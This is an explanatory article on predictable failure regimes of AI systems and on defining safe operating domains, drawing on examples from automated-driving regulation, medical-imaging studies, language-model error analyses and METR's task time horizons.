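# Predictable failure regimes of AI systems and how to identify their safe operating domains

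## What are a failure regime and a safe operating domain?

A failure regime of an AI system is a set of cases, recognisable before the system answers, on which it makes errors markedly more often than elsewhere and continues to do so on new cases. A safe operating domain is a written set of conditions of use within which testing has shown, with stated confidence, that the error rate is below a limit chosen beforehand. Both ideas are a response to the habit of summing up a system in one accuracy figure. That figure describes a whole test set, but a doctor treating a patient or a chemist making a molecule needs to know whether the system handles that kind of case well. This is true for any system, from a regression model with six inputs to a large language model.

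### How an average hides a region

An *instance* is one case that someone gives the system: a patient, an image, a molecule, a question. A *task feature* is a property of the instance that one can read off before the system answers, such as its length, its rarity or a missing measurement. A *region*, written R, is a set of instances that task features pick out, for example photographs from after dark, or patients over 80 with no kidney test on file. The error rate over the region is

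P(error | x ∈ R),

the probability that the system errs on an instance x, given that x lies in R. To estimate it, a tester divides the number of errors in the region by the number of instances there. If regions R₁, R₂ and so on cover all instances without overlap, the overall error rate is their average, weighted by how common each region is:

P(error) = P(x ∈ R₁) · P(error | x ∈ R₁) + P(x ∈ R₂) · P(error | x ∈ R₂) + …

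Suppose a test set has 900 ordinary cases and 100 unusual ones, and the system gets 2% of the ordinary cases and 32% of the unusual ones wrong. The table shows the errors in that test and in a later year, when the unusual cases have become more common.

| Region | Error rate | Cases in the test | Errors in the test | Cases later | Errors later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | 900 | 18 | 600 | 12 |
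| Unusual | 32% | 100 | 32 | 400 | 128 |
| All | – | 1,000 | 50 (5%) | 1,000 | 140 (14%) |

The overall error rate is 5%, but neither group has that rate. A tenth of the cases produces nearly two thirds of the errors. If the operator uses the system only on ordinary cases, the error rate falls to 2% at 90% *coverage*, which is the share of all instances that fall inside the permitted conditions or that the system agrees to answer. Someone else must then handle the other 100 cases, including 68 that the system would have got right.

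The last two columns show what happens to an operator who does not know it. The error rate inside each region is unchanged, but the overall rate has nearly tripled because unusual cases now make up 40% of the work. Statisticians call such a difference between the cases in testing and the cases in use a *distribution shift*. The operator could have predicted the increase from the regional rates, but not from the 5% figure.

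The smaller the region where a system fails, the harder it is to detect from the system's average accuracy. The textbook chapter *Planning for Mistakes* describes a hypothetical driverless train whose obstacle detector is right 99.99% of the time but consistently misses wheelchair users. Both can be true if wheelchair users appear in no more than one case in 10,000.

### Failure regimes, error types and chance

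People often describe an AI system's weaknesses by *error type*, meaning what a mistake looks like after it has happened, such as a language model inventing a reference or an image classifier taking a dog for a wolf. Knowing that a model sometimes invents references is useful to whoever checks its answers, but doesn't help them predict which questions will lead it to do so. A *failure regime* is the kind of input that leads to the mistake, which might be questions about little-known authors or photographs of dogs in snow. Zhou, Casares and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference in *Predictable artificial intelligence* with a delivery robot that fails to deliver a parcel. For them, the key question is whether anyone could have anticipated the failure, which a good explanation afterwards does not answer.

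Some errors don't belong to any failure regime. A program that sorts customers' complaints into five departments by picking one at random is wrong four times in five, and no more often on one kind of complaint than another, whether long or short, angry or polite. Zhou and colleagues call this sort of irreducible randomness *aleatoric* uncertainty, and distinguish it from *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information or a better predictor could in principle remove.

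In practice the two are hard to tell apart, since errors that look scattered against every feature on record may still cluster on one that nobody recorded. Most trained models are also deterministic in use, as *Planning for Mistakes* points out: the same input yields the same mistake each time, quite unlike the chance breaking of a steel axle. That does not make the mistakes mappable. A model can fail in a perfectly repeatable way on a set of inputs that no short description captures. (Language models that sample their answers add some real chance on top.)

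A region must meet four conditions to be useful as a failure regime. People must be able to recognise it before they use the system, which rules out "scans that the radiologist later relabelled". Its error rate must be high compared with the rest. It must also be large enough to matter, judged by the harm its errors cause as well as the number of cases, as the example of the wheelchair users shows. Finally, the error rate must stay high on new cases. Without this last condition, a list of the exact cases that the system got wrong in a test would qualify, with an error rate of 100%, even though it wouldn't help predict errors on new cases.

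*Planning for Mistakes* is sceptical that designers can get this far. It advises treating every prediction as possibly wrong, and building the surrounding system on the assumption that nobody can accurately anticipate how mistakes will be distributed or how frequent they will be. This is a sensible default. A fenced track, for example, protects people whether or not the obstacle detector's weak spots are known. But the same chapter also suggests screening out very dark or blurry camera images because a designer would expect poor accuracy on them. Such images are a failure regime, though the chapter doesn't use the term. The real disagreement is over how much of the error such regimes account for, which has to be settled by measurement.

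### The operational design domain in driving

An *operating domain* is the written set of conditions under which people may use a system. The best-known examples come from automated driving, where engineers use the term *operational design domain*. BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023), citing the engineering society SAE, defines this as the operating conditions a driving system is specifically designed for, including limits of place, environment and time of day. Standardland's *ODD* gives the example of a vehicle that drives only within a set area, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph.

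Real permits are written in much the same way. The California DMV (2026), the state's motor vehicle department, lists WeRide for San Jose and Santa Clara, in the daytime, in weather no worse than light rain or similar, with a limit of 50 mph. It lists Tensor Auto for San Jose only, at any hour, in mild and clear conditions or light precipitation, with a limit of 45 mph. Each of these limits is a task feature in the sense above, because one can check the location, time and weather before the car sets off.

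Weather can change during a journey, so a vehicle has to check whether it is still within its operating domain. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires the manufacturer to set the domain's boundary and the vehicle to recognise it. The conditions the vehicle must detect include rain, snow, fog, light intensity, time of day, lane markings and road category. It must also anticipate leaving its domain and, on reaching the boundary, perform a "minimal risk manoeuvre" that brings it to a safe stop. Operators sometimes act before a vehicle has to do this. In November 2026, Waymo suspended its robotaxi service in the San Francisco Bay Area during heavy rain and local flooding, as CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026) reported. The following week, it paused rides again ahead of forecast storms, according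 to ABC News' *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026).

An operational design domain states the conditions a system is designed for. It becomes a safe operating domain only when evidence shows that the error rate inside it is low enough. The University of York's *Defining the operating environment* asks developers to demonstrate that the vehicle drives safely within those conditions, detects when they no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. If developers cannot demonstrate enough safety, they may have to restrict the domain further. Like the move from 5% to 2% in the worked example, this reduces coverage to lower the error rate.

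Regulators require different kinds of evidence. California's adopted rules require most manufacturers to certify at least 50,000 autonomous test miles on public roads throughout the intended domain before they apply for a deployment permit, according to the California DMV. This requirement sets an amount of testing but no limit on errors. The European regulation comes closer to setting a limit. Under it, risk is unreasonable when the overall level exceeds that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations within the domain. Because the overall level is an average, a car could pass while doing badly on wet roads at dusk. The regulation partly covers this gap by also requiring the system to cope with all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios inside its domain.

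This way of regulating is spreading. In June 2026, a UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The draft rules described in Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) require manufacturers to specify the operating domain by geography, road type, speed limit, weather, lighting and the other road users present. Other fields use similar concepts, such as the "applicability domain" that chemists define for models of molecular properties.

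### The validity envelope

Engineers define a driving domain by starting from conditions they choose. In Predictable AI, the research programme that Zhou and colleagues set out, researchers start instead from the system's measured successes and look for the conditions in which they occur. Zhou and colleagues open with six imaginary self-driving cars, each of which completes 62.5% of journeys properly. Car A's failures depend on how winding the road is, car B's on fog, and those of cars C and D on both. For cars E and F, no simple rule based on bends and fog separates good journeys from bad, if there is a pattern at all. A passenger could make good use of car A by keeping to straight roads, but would have no such rule for car E, even though it succeeds equally often.

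The programme's central claim is therefore that an unreliable system can still be useful if people can foresee its *validity envelope*, the conditions under which they can predict that it will work. Formally, the envelope is the largest subset of cases in which the expected success rate is at least ω and a predictor forecasts success or failure with an average loss of at most σ. The loss can be the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). Both thresholds are necessary, because a system that always fails is perfectly predictable and would meet the limit on loss alone.

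Both conditions in this definition apply to averages over the subset, so the envelope can include a failure regime, as the worked example shows. A forecaster who knows the two regional rates gives every ordinary case a 98% chance of success, for an average loss of 0.98 × 0.02² + 0.02 × 0.98², or about 0.02. For unusual cases, the forecast is 68% and the average loss is about 0.22. Over all 1,000 cases, the average loss is about 0.04 and the success rate is 95%. With ω at 95% and σ at 0.05, the envelope therefore includes every case, even those in the failure regime. Raising ω to 98% leaves only the ordinary cases. Zhou and colleagues also describe a stricter rule, which admits a case only if its own forecast reaches a threshold. A threshold of 90% would exclude the unusual cases.

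Zhou and colleagues cite a 2022 experiment in which four GPT-3 language models reformatted messy data. A small assessor, meaning a separate model that predicts whether the system will succeed before the system has answered, estimated the chance of success for each case from features of the case and details of the language model, such as its size. Rejecting the cases with less than a 1% chance avoided 46% of the failures and lost 1.5% of the correct answers. The share of correct answers rose from 55.2% to 69.2%, and the figures imply a coverage of about 79%. This made the models more useful, but they were still wrong on about three in ten of the remaining cases, which is too many to call that domain safe.

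### Calibration and AUROC

An assessor's forecasts, or a system's own confidence scores, can be good in two separate ways.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated probabilities and actual success rates. A system that states 80% confidence on each of 100 answers is well calibrated at that level if 80 of them are right, and overconfident if only 60 are. Calibration matters when someone wants to use a score to set a limit, such as "answer only when the chance of error is below 5%".

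*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score ranks successes above failures. It is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. If three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.3, the success scores higher in five of the six possible success-failure pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means every success scores higher than every failure.

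Neither property guarantees the other. Halving all five of those scores would change every stated probability but not the AUROC. A forecaster could also state a 95% chance of success for each of the 1,000 cases in the worked example. These forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, since 950 are right, but their AUROC would be 0.5 because every case gets the same score. Stating 98% for ordinary cases and 68% for unusual ones is just as well calibrated and has an AUROC of about 0.78. If unusual cases rise to 40% of the total, these separate forecasts still match the results, while the flat 95% is nine percentage points too high.

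## Do AI errors cluster by features of the task?

The imaginary cars in the previous section failed either on a recognisable kind of road or with no visible pattern, and real AI systems fail in both ways. Researchers have found groups of cases on which a model's error rate is several times its average, as well as models that follow an instruction correctly and then fail when someone rewords it. The larger the share of errors that falls in recognisable groups, the more a user can gain by avoiding those groups.

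### Hidden stratification in medical images

Some of the clearest evidence for clustering comes from radiology. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different on a scan, and a test that scores only the label won't show if a model misses one of them. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) named this problem hidden stratification and reported performance differences of up to 20% on clinically important subsets.

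The most thorough way to measure this clustering is to list the subsets beforehand and have an expert label the test images accordingly. In one study, a radiologist on the team did this for 643 hip fractures. The model detected 98.1% of them overall, but only 91.1% of the 81 cervical fractures (those through the neck of the thigh bone) and 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. These rates imply that about seven of the roughly 12 missed fractures were cervical, although cervical fractures made up only an eighth of the total. The counts are small, though, with only about four misses among the subtle fractures.

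Such a list contains only the subsets that somebody thought of, but an expert can find others by looking for patterns in a model's mistakes. A radiologist reviewing a model that detects pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) on chest X-rays noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the tube used to treat the condition. The team then labelled every pneumothorax case in the test set by whether it had a drain. AUROC, here the chance that the model scores an image with the condition above one without it, was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without. Since 80% of the cases had a drain, the overall figure mostly reflected patients who had already been treated. The model did worse on untreated patients, who most need a correct diagnosis because an untreated pneumothorax can be fatal.

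Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search. They used a standard algorithm to cluster the test images by the numbers the model computes just before its answer, then compared the clusters' error rates. This worked well for pneumothorax, where 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, against 17% in the high-error cluster. It did not work well on a set of bone and joint X-rays. The model did much worse on degenerative disease than on images with metal hardware, but both subsets were about as common in the high-error cluster as in the low-error one.

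Not all of these subsets would help someone decide when to use the model. A radiographer can see a chest drain before running the model, so a hospital could choose not to rely on the model for patients without one. A hospital couldn't apply a similar rule to cervical fractures, because a fracture's location is known only after someone has found it.

Language models' errors also cluster. In *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics*, the models answered nearly all the structured questions correctly, and their errors were mainly on questions that need Bayesian probability or involve science that is still changing. Different model families gave the same wrong answers to the hardest questions, which would be unlikely if their errors were independent. The models made few errors to analyze, but a user can at least tell beforehand whether a question requires a probability calculation.

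### What a catalogue of error types leaves out

In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) classified the errors in a sample of about 7,000 failures by 83 language models on 35 datasets. Their method, ErrorMap, gives an analyst language model the question, the wrong answer, any reference answer and up to three correct answers from other models. The analyst model gives the first major error a short label, then sorts the labels into categories, revising the list batch by batch. The resulting list, ErrorAtlas, has 17 categories. The five most common (missing elements, misread specifications, faulty logic, misidentification and miscalculation) account for about 54% of the failures, compared with 29% if all 17 were equally common.

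The failures are somewhat concentrated, but that doesn't show that anyone could have predicted where they would occur. In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o was asked what the drug Tasmar contains. It described what the drug does and left out the inactive ingredients. In another, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite was asked for positive whole numbers whose cubes add up to 2001. It found 10, 10 and 1 but gave only one of the three possible orderings as its final answer. Both answers omit something the question required, but the questions have nothing obvious in common that would have warned a user.

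The labelling procedure also discards much of the information about where failures happen. Its instructions call for the name of a general ability, so a mistake about anatomy becomes a "Factual Error". They cap the number of categories, so a short list is partly a product of the method. The labels are also somewhat unstable. When the researchers reworded the instructions and compared 100 pairs of labels by hand, the two labels referred to different errors in a quarter of the pairs.

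Ashury-Tahan and colleagues wanted to explain why models fail, and their catalogue of errors suits that purpose. For example, they found that about 44% of the errors on three demanding reasoning benchmarks had little to do with reasoning and were often slips such as miscounting. But a catalogue estimates P(type | error), the share of each type among the errors, and identifying a failure regime requires P(error | x ∈ R), the error rate in a region R. Suppose a model makes 100 errors on 1,000 questions, half of them long and half short, and 60 of the errors are omissions. The errors might divide equally between long and short questions, or 90 might fall on the long ones and 10 on the short. The catalogue could be identical in both cases, but avoiding long questions would reduce the error rate only in the second, from 10% to 2%.

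*The Architecture of Errors* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work that found a more extreme concentration of errors on HumanEval, a set of programming problems with automatic tests. Two Python error types, AssertionError and NameError, made up 86.35% of the failures of 14 models. Python raises an AssertionError when a condition in the test is false, so on HumanEval it largely means a wrong answer. A NameError means that the code uses a name it never defined. Neither label helps predict which problems a model will get wrong.

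Arbuzov and colleagues use such figures to argue that reliability becomes manageable once a system has one fixed use, such as reviewing contracts from a single jurisdiction. Across all possible uses, new kinds of failure can keep appearing, so no finite list of fixes will cover them all. Within a fixed use, they expect most failures to come from a small recurring set that tens of targeted fixes could largely cover. They call the slow growth of this set a postulate and note that nobody had published a plot of distinct error types against failures examined, which would test it.

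Some fixes aimed at one type of error do work. Letting a model run Python for its arithmetic raised its score on GSM-Hard, a mathematics test, from 20.1% to 61.5%. This supports repairing systems by error type, but it would do so even if errors were spread evenly over all questions, so it is not evidence that they cluster. Arbuzov and colleagues acknowledge that each category's share of errors does not identify which of a model's decisions are prone to fail.

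### No level of difficulty without errors

People expect a system that handles hard questions to handle easy ones too, so difficulty is an obvious feature to test. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families, released between 2020 and 2023. The models added numbers, solved anagrams, answered questions about cities and science, and transformed text or data. The researchers chose a measure of difficulty for each kind of task, such as the number of carried digits in a sum or letters in an anagram. They converted each measure to a scale from 0 to 100, based on people's estimates of the percentage of people likely to fail, and averaged the results over 15 wordings of each task.

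Errors partly clustered by difficulty. Accuracy fell noticeably as difficulty rose, and the two were highly correlated except for the BLOOM models on addition. A person's sense of difficulty is therefore a usable guide to where errors are more likely. But errors remained at every level of difficulty. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct even on the easiest questions, and GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty. The exception was science, where GPT-4 was almost perfect on the easier questions.

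Newer models declined fewer questions than older ones and gave more wrong answers instead. Models declined hard questions only slightly more often than easy ones, if at all, so the questions they answered did not form a safe region. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues also asked people to judge the models' answers, and found a safe region only for easy additions and a wider range of anagrams, both of which are simple to verify.

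"Easy" is relative in these results. Most of the people who helped set the difficulty scale were not experts, and a question about the largest city near Toronto scores 92 on it. The geography task therefore probably contains few questions that most people would get right, so errors at its easy end are less surprising than a failure on "Add 3913 and 92". The researchers give that sum as an example of a prompt that a model can get wrong even when it can do much longer sums.

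The study also leaves out models that reason at length or use external tools. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues separately collected examples of the same kinds of problem in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and LLaMA 3.1 405B. These examples were hand-picked, so they show that such failures still happened, but not how often. For models from 2025 and 2026, there are better measurements of a related problem, whether success on one prompt carries over to a nearly identical one.

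### Ten versions of one request

In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) started from IFEval, a set of 541 prompts with requirements that a program can check, such as a minimum word count. They used a language model to write nine close variants of each prompt. Three reword it, three add a compatible extra instruction, and three change a detail, for example from "at least 400 words" to "around 450 words". Their measure, reliable@10, gives credit only if a model passes all ten versions. GPT-5, which had the best score of the 46 models tested, passed 95.9% of the original prompts but only 78.4% of the sets of ten.

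This is evidence of scatter, because a user has no obvious way to tell which version will fail. But the failures are not independent. If GPT-5 had an independent 95.9% chance of passing each version, it would pass all ten about 66% of the time (0.959¹⁰). The actual figure is higher, so its failures must cluster on certain prompts to some extent. The difference is proportionally much larger for the small model Qwen3-0.6B. It passed 58.0% of the original prompts, which would give 0.4% for all ten if failures were independent, but it scored 22.2%. If the variants are harder than the originals, as seems likely, the independent figures would be lower and the evidence of clustering stronger.

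Part of this clustering has a visible cause, such as how a prompt words a length requirement. In a pilot experiment, Dong and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B 10,944 prompts that asked for different lengths. The model had more trouble with "around" a number of words than with "at least" or "at most". But even changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" could make many of the cases fail, and that would not be a sensible place to set the boundary of an operating domain.

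Failures that look arbitrary to a user may still be predictable from the model's internal activations. In two small models, a simple classifier used the activations from before the model had written anything to predict whether it would succeed, with an AUROC of about 0.76. The models' stated confidence predicted success little better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.52 and 0.55.

Agents, which are language models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks, have similar problems. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They found no systematic relationship between difficulty and robustness on GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks at three difficulty levels.

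This finding is consistent with difficulty predicting failure, because robustness here means accuracy after a disturbance, such as a reworded instruction or a failing tool, divided by accuracy without it. An agent that falls from 90% to 81% on easy tasks and from 30% to 27% on hard ones has a robustness of 0.9 on both, although its error rate after the disturbance is nearly four times as high on the hard tasks. The finding suggests that disturbances reduce accuracy by roughly the same proportion at each difficulty level. The evidence is weak for tool faults and changed data formats, because most models handled them so well that there was little variation to explain.

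Results also vary when the same task is repeated. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, turning off random sampling where the model allowed it, and agents that could solve a task often did not solve it on all five runs. On GAIA, though, consistency typically rose or fell steadily as tasks became harder. *Beyond accuracy*, which tested twelve models for automating medical assessment over three runs, reports that several looked excellent on one run and failed outright on another.

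### Bias and variance in "The Hot Mess of AI"

Mistakes that change from run to run need separating from mistakes that a model repeats. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, did this by putting each question to a model at least 30 times in most experiments and splitting the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the gap between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance measures how far individual answers stray from that average. Hägele and colleagues define *error-incoherence* as the share of total error that comes from variance. At 0, the model always gives the same answer, so any error repeats, and at 1, its errors have no consistent direction.

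The table applies this to three invented multiple-choice questions with four options each. It codes an answer as four numbers, with 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the rest, and measures error as the average squared distance from the code of the correct answer. Every wrong choice then counts as 2. (The paper's main results use a different distance, but its authors found the same pattern with squared distance.)

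| Question | Correct answer | Wrong answers | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trap | 40% | 60% on one option | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| Hard | 40% | 20% on each option | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| Easy | 94% | 2% on each option | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.115 | 96% |

The trap and the hard question both have a 60% error rate, but their shares of variance differ. The content of a mistake is equally random on the hard and easy questions, since no wrong option is more likely than another, but the model makes mistakes ten times as often on the hard question.

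Hägele and colleagues found that variance makes up a growing share of the error as models reason for longer or take more actions. Their experiments covered Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models, and the trend appeared on science questions, coding tasks and tests of AI safety. Because questions that draw long reasoning are also harder, difficulty alone could have explained the trend. They therefore also compared answers to the same question, splitting them at the median reasoning length. Variance made up a substantially larger share of the error in the longer half, although accuracy was about the same.

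Failures can still be mapped when variance accounts for a growing share of error. A failure regime depends on how the error rate differs between kinds of question, whereas variance describes how a model's answers to one question differ between runs. If each of 1,000 questions carries an independent 60% chance of error, nobody can predict which ones will fail or what the wrong answers will be, but the total number of errors will almost always lie between 550 and 650. An operator who can recognise such questions can leave them out without knowing what the mistakes would be.

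The paper's own data fit this account, since accuracy was lower on questions that drew longer reasoning. The model produces this reasoning only as it answers, so its length is not a feature of the task. But reasoning length was correlated across Qwen3 models of different sizes, so the length of one model's reasoning could help flag questions that are hard for another.

The split between bias and variance matters more for choosing a remedy. When Hägele and colleagues averaged several answers from o4-mini, variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while bias stayed the same. In the table, taking the most common of many answers would give the right answer to the hard question, where the correct option leads by 40% to 20%, but the wrong answer to the trap. Agents can seldom use this remedy because many of their actions cannot be undone and retried.

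### How far clustering is established

Error rates differ between recognisable groups of cases, and this is well established for both image classifiers and language models. Researchers have found groups of questions with high error rates in MMLU, which tests general knowledge, and in MathCAMPS, which tests school mathematics.

It is less certain how much of the total error such groups contain. In the hip-fracture data, more than half of the misses occurred in an eighth of the cases, but these figures are based on about a dozen misses by one model. The reliable@10 scores show that failures are concentrated on particular prompts far more than would be expected by chance, but they do not show which features, if any, those prompts share. Catalogues of error types do not settle this because they count only failures.

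A safe operating domain needs low error rates, and this is where the evidence is weakest. Language models from 2020 to 2023 made fewer errors on questions that humans find easier, but errors did not become rare, except for GPT-4 on science. However, difficulty for humans is only one rough feature of a task. Scoring each question on the separate demands it makes, such as knowledge or reasoning, may define the boundaries of a safe domain more precisely.

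## Which features of a task make failure likely, and why?

How hard a task is for humans only roughly predicts whether a language model will fail at it, because models acquire their abilities differently. A person who can decode a message by shifting each letter back 13 places in the alphabet can also do it with 12, but in 2023 GPT-4 was much better with 13 than with 12. Researchers who know what causes such a gap can predict where else it will appear and whether a better model will close it.

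### Rare tasks and improbable answers

Language models begin their training by predicting the next word of text from the internet. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) reasoned that this would affect performance on every later task. They predicted that models would be more accurate when a task is common in internet text, when the correct answer is probable text and, to a lesser extent, when the input is probable text. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on eleven tasks, many with a fixed rule that works equally well on probable and improbable text. The table gives some of GPT-4's results.

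| Task | What varied | Common or probable | Rare or improbable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding a simple cipher | Answer | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing a sequence of words | Answer | 97% | 53% |
| Translating into Pig Latin | Variant of the task | 42% | 23% |
| Encoding in a simple cipher | Input | 21% | 11% |

The probability of an answer can matter even when a rule determines it. As an invented example, suppose a model applies the cipher imperfectly, so that the coded letters favour the correct sentence over a wrong one by 20 to 1. If the wrong sentence is 100 times as probable as the correct one in ordinary text, the combined odds favour the wrong sentence by 5 to 1. A model that applied the rule perfectly would rule out the wrong sentence, however probable it was. In one of the paper's examples, the correct answer was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning". GPT-4 answered "Wait,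 we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet", which is fluent English but has little to do with the coded message.

Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, reduced this effect but did not remove it. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The model's accuracy at decoding ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The gap between common and rare tasks had mostly gone. For example, it scored 100% at forming acronyms from the first letters of words and 99.9% from the second letters. But scores this high leave little room to show a gap, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. In one, where every word in a list began with "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse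 order.

*EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 80 programming problems. The best models solved all of them in Python and JavaScript. In five obscure languages, the highest score was 11.2%, even though the prompts included each language's documentation. GPT-5.4 achieved that score in Befunge-98, with up to five rounds of feedback from running its code. The nine problems it solved were all from the easiest of four difficulty levels.

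The inventors of these languages made them awkward on purpose, so rarity is not the only reason for this gap. A program in Whitespace, for instance, consists entirely of spaces, tabs and line breaks. The models' results across the five languages also don't follow the order of rarity. The models did best in Befunge-98, which has 86 tagged projects on the code-sharing site GitHub, and solved nothing in Whitespace, which has 125.

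Whether a model fails at tasks in rare programming languages can depend heavily on its tools. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra let six coding agents edit files and run programs while working in four such languages. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program to generate the Brainfuck or Befunge-98 code, which turned a rare task into a common one. The best agent scored 88.4 percentage points above the worst. An operating domain that excludes rare languages may therefore be too narrow for a model with tools, even if it is right for the same model without them.

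### Rare facts

A model can work out an unfamiliar rule, but it must have stored a fact such as the year a museum opened, or be able to look it up. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, cites estimates that models store about two to four bits of factual knowledge per parameter (a number adjusted during training). Li argues that because most facts appear in few documents, each model has a frequency cutoff and mainly remembers facts that appear more often than that.

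Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity. Across 93 models of known size, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of parameters, which accounted for 91% of the variation in accuracy between models. Newer models showed no detectable advantage over older ones of the same size, so a later release date is a poor reason to widen a model's operating domain for questions about rare facts.

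Larger models lower the cutoff, but even a model with 1.6 trillion parameters could not reliably identify the field of a computer scientist with 10 to 50 citations and name one real piece of their work.

Users can often judge how rare a subject is before they ask about it, for example by counting citations or web pages. These counts are an imperfect guide, since Li found that models can respond quite differently to two researchers with similar citation counts. The probability of the answer is harder to judge because the user doesn't know the answer yet, although a list of serial numbers is clearly less predictable than an ordinary sentence.

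Models also fail differently on rare subjects. *Beyond Questions* (2026) compared models' knowledge of 600 people, places and other entities, grouped by how many statements each has in the database Wikidata. From the least to the most popular group, GPT-5.4's recall (the share of known facts it produced) rose from 24% to 39%, while its precision (the share of its statements that were correct) rose only from 76% to 79%. DeepSeek V3.2's precision rose from 51% to 63%. On obscure subjects, GPT-5.4 mainly omitted more facts, whereas DeepSeek V3.2 was also wrong more often. A user who can tolerate omissions but not false statements could therefore use GPT-5.4 on a wider range of subjects than DeepSeek V3.2.

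### Errors that accumulate with length

A long task gives a system more chances to go wrong. If each step has the same independent chance of error e, and one error spoils the result, the chance of completing n steps correctly is

P(success) = (1 − e)ⁿ.

With an error rate of e = 0.1% per step, a 500-step task succeeds about 61% of the time and a 1,000-step task about 37%. Cutting e to 0.01% raises the success rate for 500 steps to 95%. On this account, better models will still fail more often on longer tasks, but dividing the error rate by ten allows tasks about ten times as long at the same reliability.

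Real tasks depart from the formula because steps are neither equally risky nor independent. Arbuzov and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that only 5–10% of tokens (words or parts of words) are key decisions that depend on distant context. If k of the n tokens are key, the formula becomes

P(success) = (1 − e_key)ᵏ · (1 − e_non)ⁿ⁻ᵏ,

where e_key and e_non are the error rates on key tokens and the rest. Suppose 50 of 500 steps are key, with a 1% error rate, and the others are never wrong. The chance of success is about 61%, as before. But if doubling the task to 1,000 steps adds only ten key decisions, it falls to 55% instead of 37%. What matters is how many hard decisions a task contains, and a long task that mostly repeats easy work may have few of them.

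Errors may also share a cause. A model that misreads an instruction may get every later step wrong, while one that reads it correctly may make no mistakes, so more tasks succeed than would if errors were independent. Agents can also correct some mistakes before they spoil the result, for example by running the code they wrote.

### Success against human working time

Nobody knows in advance how many steps an agent will take, so METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the task length at which it is expected to succeed half the time, and its 80% horizon as the length at which it is expected to succeed 80% of the time.

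METR published its newest results in November 2026 in the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

A safe limit on task length is far below a model's 50% horizon. If a model has a 50% horizon of 40 hours and its errors are equally likely in every hour of work, it would reach 80% success on tasks of about 13 hours, and 99% only on tasks of about 35 minutes.

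Success falls unevenly as tasks get longer. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for the systems barely changed between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily with task length outside that range. Lowering a limit on task length from 30 minutes to 10 would therefore exclude more tasks for little gain in reliability.

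The human times are uncertain. As of January, METR (2026) had measured them for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the rest. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis. The trend is therefore more certain than any particular limit in hours, but defining an operating domain requires such a limit.

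A horizon measured on test tasks also may not carry over to everyday work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared estimated METR horizons at 80% success with data from work inside two AI companies. The estimates were 33 times as long as the horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. These ratios are rough because Naam estimated the METR horizons from the models' scores on a general capability index, but even a much smaller gap would make it unsafe to use METR's test results to set limits for everyday work.

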